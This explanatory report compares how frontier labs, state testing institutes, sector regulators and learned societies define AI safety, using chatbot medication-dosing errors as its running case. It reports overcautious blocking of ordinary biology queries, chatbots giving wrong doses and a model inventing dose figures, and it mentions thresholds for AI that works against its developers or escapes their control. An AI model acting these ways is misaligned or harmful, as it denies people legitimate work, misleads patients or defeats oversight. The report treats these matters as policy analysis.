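# Sector regulators, learned societies and frontier labs: who defines AI safety

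## What "AI safety" means and who has a say in it

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence, but the people who do it disagree about which harms the term covers. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety policies focus mainly on catastrophic risk, meaning very large loss of life or damage, or people losing control of AI. The state institutes that test their models mostly do the same. Sector regulators are public bodies with legal powers over one field, such as medicines, banking or aviation. They tie safety to harm in that field, such as a missed diagnosis, an unsuitable loan or a failed payment system. Many learned societies, the membership bodies of scholars and professionals, also take this approach. Since 2023, official policy has used both meanings, often calling both "AI safety".

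### A wrong dose

In November 2026 France's medicines regulator, the Agence nationale de sécurité du médicament et des produits de santé (ANSM), warned in *Médicaments et traitements*, a notice to the public, that an AI's advice on medicines can be dangerous. The agency had received eight reports of medication incidents that followed AI consultations between 2024 and 2026, and one of the incidents put a patient in hospital, according to What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026). Claereboudt's *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses* (2026) attributes most of the harm to dosing errors. The agency advised people to check every chatbot answer against the package leaflet or with a health professional, according to Loupia's *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments* (2026).

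Eight is a very small number of reports, and it leaves out errors that nobody reported, such as when a patient took the wrong dose and felt nothing, or never told the doctor about the chatbot.

Controlled tests reveal more about how such errors arise. For *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), a team at Leipzig University took the medication lists of 100 elderly hospital patients and asked four chatbots whether the doses suited each patient's kidney function. (Kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so an ordinary dose can build up to a harmful level when they fail.) The team asked each question in English and German, repeated the process eight days later, and scored the 1,600 answers largely on completeness, sourcing and correct dosing. Scores ranged from −19% to 95.2%. With three of the four chatbots, answers got worse as kidney function declined,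 so the patients with the least margin for error tended to get the worst advice, though the average potential harm was mild at worst. The team ran these tests in October 2024, on models the labs have since replaced. A newer comparison, which Hughes reported in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (2026), also found dosing errors in general-use models, but it comes from Doximity, which sells a dose-checking tool and found its own tool better. It is unclear how often current models get doses wrong.

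A medicines regulator regards any such error as a safety failure in the ordinary sense, even if nobody meant harm and only one patient was affected. In *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) described its job as ensuring that medicines and medical devices work and are "acceptably safe", with benefits that justify the risks. A medicine passes that test only at a given dose for a given kind of patient, so the judgement behind its approval no longer applies when advice moves a patient off that dose.

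A lab's catastrophic-risk policy does not cover the same dosing error. Such a policy, called a frontier safety framework, links dangerous model capabilities to tests and safeguards. Stronger safeguards apply once a model reaches a capability threshold, for instance when it could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A wrong dose harms one patient at a time, far below the scale these policies address. It also results from a lack of ability, while the thresholds measure abilities a model has gained. A model that learned more pharmacology might stop making the error and also move closer to a threshold.

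In May 2026 the family of a college student sued OpenAI, alleging that he followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing substances and died of an overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). Even if a court upholds the allegation, this grave failure would fall outside a policy written for mass casualties. Labs address medical errors under other headings, such as product quality, usage rules or compliance with local law. For example, in January 2026 OpenAI was holding ChatGPT Health back from the UK and the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures, as Pye reported in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026).

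However, the regulator has less power over the case than its vocabulary suggests. Whether medical device law applies depends largely on a product's intended purpose, the use its maker states for it. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* explains how to write that statement. The agency wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a language model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer directs it only toward general purposes and makes no medical claim. Such a chatbot is outside the regulatory perimeter, the limit of what a regulator may act on, so its maker has no duty under device law to carry out post-market surveillance, which means monitoring a product's performance and harms once it is in use.

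Participants in an MHRA workshop in February 2026 were unhappy with this. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views, not the agency's policy. They treated outputs about dosage changes as a sign of medical purpose and gave little weight to disclaimers. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

### Broad, catastrophic and engineering senses

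In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini name two rival usages of the term. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size of the harm is irrelevant, so bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and medical dosing errors count alongside bioterrorism. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harm from future AI systems.

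The Safety Conception is broad, but it does not cover every moral question about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people an algorithm has already wronged, and on systems that would help people flourish, because none of it is mainly about reducing harm.

They also found both conceptions in the same texts. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, as they read it, defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then described it as particularly concerned with existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably final. To explain the pattern, they use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people think they are using, and an operative concept, which actually governs what they include. Many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but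 then write mission statements and introductory essays about catastrophe. The evidence is a selection of such texts and not a survey, so it shows that the habit exists but not how common it is. The word "future" is also out of date, since labs now run their catastrophic-risk tests on models they are about to release.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour the broad conception, were defining a field of research, but official documents also divide between broad and narrow conceptions. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) shows this by comparing two of them. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* included discrimination and unintended harm under its principle of safe and effective systems. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 aimed mainly at models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy either document without satisfying the other.

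Engineers were using the word "safety" long before this dispute. In conventional safety science, on Wang's account, it means keeping risk within an acceptable threshold while people use a technology under its standard operating conditions. Engineers apply this test to the whole system in use: the machine, its operators, their training, the rules they follow and the place they work in. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University applies the idea to AI under the label "sociotechnical". The essay takes up the researcher Roel Dobbe's complaint that people who treat safety as a property of an AI system have confused it with "model reliability". It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina. The levee break led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

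On this view, whether a wrong dose causes harm depends partly on who reads the chatbot's answer. A pharmacist who spots the mistake and corrects it has prevented the harm, although the model is as unreliable as before. A patient alone at home has no such check. Disclaimers also matter less, because asking a chatbot about one's tablets is surely ordinary use. The Knight essay points to the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for failures arising even from "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, whether or not the contract forbids it.

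Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a narrower view, the Engineering Conception, on which work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. They object that this would exclude theoretical work on misaligned AI and proposals for licensing models. The sociotechnical claim is about where harm comes from and is compatible with any view of how large a harm must be to matter. Nuclear plant engineers worry about both meltdowns and a technician's burned hand.

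Engineers also distinguish safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for resistance to deliberate attack. Its examples of safety problems include a language model giving wrong medical advice that a user relies on, and an AI pursuing goals nobody gave it. By these definitions, an attacker who tricks a model into producing malicious code causes a security failure, so some of what labs classify as safety would count as security.

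### Who can do what

Frontier labs have the most direct control. They decide what a model learns from, which requests it should refuse, and when and in which countries it goes on sale. If a lab keeps a model's weights private, nobody else can retrain it, and outsiders usually need the lab's cooperation to test it before release.

Sector regulators have legal powers. A regulator's mandate is the set of objectives, powers and limits that the law gives it. Depending on that mandate, it may license a product, inspect a firm, fine it or ban a sale. Outside its mandate, it can do little more than warn, which is roughly what the ANSM did. Its powers within the mandate may also be too weak. In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up, recommended that the agency receive stronger enforcement powers.

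The state institutes run tests and develop testing methods. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and neither can forbid a company to release a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises AISI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. These cases are meant to show that a model cannot cause large-scale harm, so they cannot cover dosing errors, however often they happen.

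Learned societies and professional bodies persuade, train and set norms. When the health commission reported, the Royal College of Radiologists promised to support doctors' training in AI and to influence national policy (*RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*). Such norms may change what a doctor does with a chatbot's answer, but they do not bind the company that made the chatbot. To bind the company, a society has to convince a regulator, a legislature or the company itself.

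### From the white paper to 2026

- March 2023: The MHRA published its note on language models on the 3rd. On the 29th the UK government issued a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which relied on existing regulators.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose idea of safe AI ran from civil rights to biosecurity.
- November 2023: The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched its AI Safety Institute; the US announced one of its own. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether explicit deepfakes in the hands of an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened.
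- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed commitments to publish frontier safety frameworks.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US institute became CAISI.
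- September 2025: The MHRA launched its health commission on the 26th, the date it gives in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*.
- September 2026: The commission published its recommendations, after hearing from more than 12,000 people.
- November 2026: The ANSM issued its warning about AI advice on medicines.

Central bankers, whose mandates concern banks and payments, also called during 2026 for tests of frontier models, the kind of scrutiny associated with the labs and the state institutes. Labs, in turn, have endorsed regulation by sector, so the two sides do not divide neatly into camps.

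The overlap goes back to at least 2016, when Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several colleagues wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper set much of the field's early technical agenda. It was about accidents, which it described, in a passage quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems. An AI system that recommends the wrong dose of a drug fits that description well. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the health commission's technology working group, holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind.

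Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for different communities to work together under it without agreeing on a definition. That looseness may be useful, but it also makes it easy to mistake a disagreement about wording for one about substance. The two camps are rivals only if scrutiny of one kind of harm takes staff, money, legislative time or public attention away from the other, and whether it does is an empirical question.

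## How frontier labs define safety, and how their definition entered law

Frontier labs set out their working definition of safety in frontier safety frameworks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three began as voluntary promises about a few extreme dangers. Governments have since adopted much the same list of dangers in an international agreement, the work of their testing institutes, an EU code and three American state laws.

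### From threat model to release

The frameworks describe much the same steps in different terms. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the process starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to do great damage or how the model could do it by itself. One threat model concerns a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the capability threshold for this threat when it could significantly help such a person make or obtain the weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results.

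Anthropic's policy gives staff a lot of discretion in evaluating models. The company's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests it specified in advance. Anthropic dropped that approach in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often, and it now uses all the available evidence to argue whether a model has reached a threshold.

Anthropic applies a set of safeguards if a model may have reached the weapons threshold. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and it uses security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

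The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether to release a model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. A release needs explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for it depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic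 still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Otherwise, crossing a threshold calls for stronger safeguards and a published explanation of why the benefits justify the risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. The Critical level stayed hypothetical until August 2026, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached it. By September, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its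 *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Which dangers make the list

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table compares the third version of its framework, from September 2025, with the Anthropic and OpenAI documents.

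| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold, though it tests for them | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that works against its developers or escapes control | Threshold | Related abilities under research | Tracked, with an exploratory approach |
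| Large-scale manipulation of people | No threshold | Removed in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
| Wrong medical, legal or financial advice | No | No | No |

The last row follows from how the labs define severity. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no general figure and uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For new biological and chemical weapons, its benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

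The rest of the list is less stable. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, saying it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. According to The Decoder, OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Political manipulation can fail the last criterion, since it may work slowly and people may recover from it.

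Experts disagreed about OpenAI's update to its Preparedness Framework. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to emerging threats, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried (Fortune, 2025). The commentator Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas, and warned that the company's own list of changes was incomplete.

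Five months later Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The two companies disagreed on whether manipulation belonged among the severe risks.

Labs can also give a lot of attention to a danger that isn't on the list. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company tests every major model's hacking ability and blocks many hacking requests. The list may change again soon, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

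### A biology judgement from September 2026

A system card is the report a lab publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

Anthropic tested the model against two thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, covers helping people with basic training produce known weapons. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past DNA synthesis companies' screening and still assemble into a virus, meeting all the criteria for only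 one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts much about real viruses and plans to retire it. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had with earlier models, and applied the matching safeguards.

A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few specialists in the world whose expertise they would otherwise need. The automated results were strong here too. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences and asked the model to predict how well each one would function and to design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and the model scored above their 90th percentile on prediction.

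Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but insufficient, so it also relied on people who had worked with the model. Biology experts rated the model's helpfulness at a median of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' work from the general microbiologists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that the model can replace some expertise, though Anthropic noted that specialists still caught technical problems the model had missed.

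The company concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached CB-2. It cited a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreadings of the scientific literature and badly calibrated technical advice. Reviewers had found errors of scale and "yield and dose figures that proved to be guesses". A medicines regulator would treat the model's habit of making up doses as the hazard, but in this assessment it is mildly reassuring because it means that a weapons team would still need a human expert.

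The judgement has become harder. In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, after an exercise in which no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision but doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

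Safeguards against weapons also affect ordinary users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work can look like normal research. In August it cut those blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Toxicology also informs overdose treatment, so such a block may keep some doctors from getting a useful answer.

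### How labs handle other harms

For less than catastrophic harms, Anthropic's policy refers readers to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The Usage Policy bans some uses and sets conditions on others. For example, a business that uses Claude to give consumers advice on health care or finance must have a qualified professional review the advice first.

The September system card has a separate chapter of tests based largely on those rules. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. When testers reached the model directly, as an outside developer would, 94.67% of its responses were harmless, the lowest rate of the five models compared. The rate was higher on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, at 99.53%, because the service gives the model standing safety instructions. Illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between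 the model and its predecessor, Opus 5. In one case the model refused to name an injection dose, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counts such procedural detail as a failure, though some drug workers would probably approve of the answer.

The model did worse in long conversations. When simulated users talked about suicide or self-harm over many messages, it responded appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations (±14 percentage points) without the standing instructions and 94% (±7 points) with them. In child safety conversations, the figures were 84% and 100%. These tests left out some safeguards used in the live product, but they suggest that safety depends heavily on the company that builds an app on top of the model. Anthropic encourages those developers to add their own safety instructions.

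No capability threshold applies to any of these scores. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require Anthropic to hold back a model that handles 60% of such conversations well, or to explain publicly why the model's benefits justify releasing it. The company may still act voluntarily, and it publishes the scores, so outsiders can examine them.

Anthropic covers medical accuracy in the card's chapter on capabilities, alongside coding and mathematics. It reports scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. In the chapter on safeguards, Anthropic states that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition". This wording is close to a statement of intended purpose, on which medical device law depends.

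OpenAI also publishes work of this kind, including a community safety report and new protections for teenagers in October 2026. Both appear on its *Safety* news page beside its work on cyber risk.

### The Seoul commitments and the state institutes

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were the first international text to adopt the framework model. Each signatory had to publish its framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also had to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

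The commitments do not list the severe risks or quantify them. Companies set their own thresholds, and governments may advise. A company could therefore have included medical harm, but the text gave it no reason to. No regulator could penalise a company that broke its promise.

State institutes had started with a wider brief. The UK's original plan for AISI covered societal impacts as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new brief also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which harm individuals, so it was not limited to catastrophic risks.

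The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, changed in a similar way. When it became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as a break with censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems for hidden access and covert influence. These instructions left out bias and individual rights, which the Biden administration had treated as part of AI safety. Both institutes test models largely through voluntary agreements with labs.

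### Four risks in the EU code

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that arise from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must then look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A dosing error that a popular chatbot repeated to millions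 of people could arguably qualify, but the company would have to identify that risk itself.

The code has in turn changed what labs write down. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its voluntary Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI (2026) says the new document explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code, and that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation. Google DeepMind's addition came two months after the code, though the timing does not prove that the code caused it.

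Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. Anthropic's September system card refers to a harmful manipulation threshold that is not in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A version of the model without its trained refusals scored within that threshold's range on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated targets instead of people.

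### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts numbers on catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular type. The model must have:

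- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "single incident" excludes harm that builds up across separate events. If a chatbot gave a thousand patients the wrong dose on a thousand different days and each was badly hurt, the total would be far above 50, but the harm would not come from a single incident, and bad advice is not one of the listed types anyway. Fifty is still a much lower threshold than OpenAI's thousands, so the law covers some disasters that the company's own definition of severe harm would not.

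SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out models trained with less compute, however capable. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state requires each company to set the thresholds in its own framework and then holds the company to them. That may be one reason for the separate compliance documents. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere.

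New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set its own threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act close to California's law. The amended act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in The Paypers, a payments industry publication. Its oversight office is in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

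Illinois's SB 315, which is similar in scope, takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

GovAI considers the labs' frameworks a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The borrowing is easy to see in the weapons, cyber and control categories. Other statutes already covered medical devices, lending and consumer protection, and the sponsors of these bills were trying to fill a gap, so the labs were not necessarily the reason everyday harm was left out.

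### Proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI but had passed none of them, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

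Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make releasing AI more like bringing a medicine to market. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

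The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could cover harm well short of catastrophe, such as an AI agent damaging a stranger's computer system. It would probably not cover harm to a patient who followed a chatbot's advice, because the patient is a user, not a third party. All three proposals regulate the model and its developer, and leave particular uses, such as diagnosis or lending, to the agencies that already oversee them.

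### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Because SB 53 makes companies follow frameworks they write themselves, a vague threshold in a framework can become a vague legal duty. Critics complain mainly that nobody can measure the thresholds well and that the companies that set them also decide whether they have crossed them.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic's risk assessments depend on "vibes". The company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, usually a good one in his view, but doesn't make clear which result would have changed its mind. Anthropic (2026) partly conceded this in February, when it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It has since stopped running many of its automated tests for that threshold because recent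 models had passed the highest human scores. Aviation authorities, by comparison, can hold manufacturers to numerical limits on how often a catastrophic failure may occur.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also depends heavily on definitions. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically (in practice, doubles) for reasons that plausibly come from automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling must show up in the overall pace of progress, so the threshold would not apply if AI tools contributed a great deal but only offset a slowdown in other sources of progress. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic held that Mythos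 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The two sides may be measuring different things. Anthropic's policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers, and the company chose which of them counts.

When Anthropic decides that a model has not crossed this threshold, it also removes the main trigger for a compulsory external review of its regular risk reports. The company requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

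Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who assesses a lab's risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The labs reply that fixed tests go out of date quickly. The biology case partly supports them, because the model would have seemed more dangerous on automated scores alone than the experts found it to be. Anthropic has also reported its own lapses, including finishing evaluations three days late and running some without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Omitting those techniques could have made the model look safer than it was.

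Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about who should set the rules. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Until that arrangement exists, Anthropic promises a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its judgements about risk were right.

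## How a legal mandate decides what counts as harm

Frontier labs write their own definitions of severe harm and can change them, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its list. Sector regulators have much less choice because a legislature sets their mandates. A harm outside a regulator's mandate is left to another body or to no one. The UK is a clear example because its 2023 AI policy relied on existing regulators instead of a general AI law.

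### From statute to remedy

Suppose a food factory installs an AI vision system to stop a packing machine whenever a worker reaches into it. The system fails to recognise a gloved hand, and the worker loses a finger.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the objective of protecting people at work and others whom the work puts at risk. If a factory machine cuts off a worker's finger, the injury counts as harm under the Act. HSE regulates both the employer and the machine's maker, since it also oversees the design and supply of workplace machinery. The employer must report the amputation, and that report prompts HSE to act. Inspectors check whether the employer assessed the risk beforehand and reduced it "so far as is reasonably practicable", meaning until further precautions would cost grossly more than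 they were worth. Inspectors can order the factory to stop using the machine, and HSE can prosecute.

HSE has a case only if every link in this chain is present. If a shop used the same software and it wrongly flagged a customer as a thief, HSE would have no case because nobody would be injured. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, might have one.

The table shows the chain for HSE and four other UK bodies: the MHRA, the Bank of England, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat their customers.

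| Link | MHRA | FCA | Bank of England | CAA | HSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory objective | Medicines and devices that work and are acceptably safe | Well-functioning markets and protected consumers | Financial stability | Safe aviation, with duties on security and consumers | Health and safety at work |
| Recognised harm | Injury or illness from a product | Unsuitable loans or advice, unfair treatment | Failed payments, failing banks, lost credit | Accidents and near misses | Death, injury or illness from work |
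| Regulated firm or product | Makers of medicines and medical devices | Authorised financial firms | Banks, insurers and payment systems | Aircraft, airlines, airports, air traffic control | Employers and makers of work equipment |
| Trigger for action | Application or incident report | Complaints or a supervisor's findings | Stress test result or major outage | Application or safety report | Inspection or reported injury |
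| Evidence required | Data showing that benefits justify risks | Records of how customers fared | Data on capital and resilience | Failure analysis and tests | Risk assessment and proof of precautions |
| Remedy | Removal from the market, prosecution | Fines, compensation, limits on business | Capital requirements, directions to firms | Refusing or suspending approval | Orders to stop, prosecution |

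Four of the five regulators can act when an AI system hurts one person. The Bank of England looks mainly for damage to the financial system as a whole. Its mandate therefore already covers a kind of catastrophe, though the Bank measures it in failed payments rather than deaths. All five depend on regulated firms for much of their evidence, so they may struggle even to find out what happened when an unregulated company is responsible for an error.

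### Five principles and no new powers

The white paper of March 2023 gave regulators five principles to apply within their existing remits:

- safety, which also covers security and reliability;
- transparency, so that people can find out how a system works;
- fairness, which rules out unfair discrimination and infringement of people's legal rights;
- accountability, meaning that it is clear who answers for a system;
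- contestability, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept this design in the government's response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It argued that the level of risk depends on where and how people use AI, so for most systems it makes more sense to regulate the use than the technology. The same language model might draft both marketing copy and hospital discharge notes, but only mistakes in the discharge notes can leave a patient without the right treatment.

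The principles had no statutory force. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a legal duty on regulators to take account of them, but DSIT preferred to stay flexible and keep the question under review. The safety principle calls for AI systems to work in a "robust, secure and safe way" and for risks to be continually identified and managed. It does not specify which risks, so each regulator had to decide that based on its own mandate.

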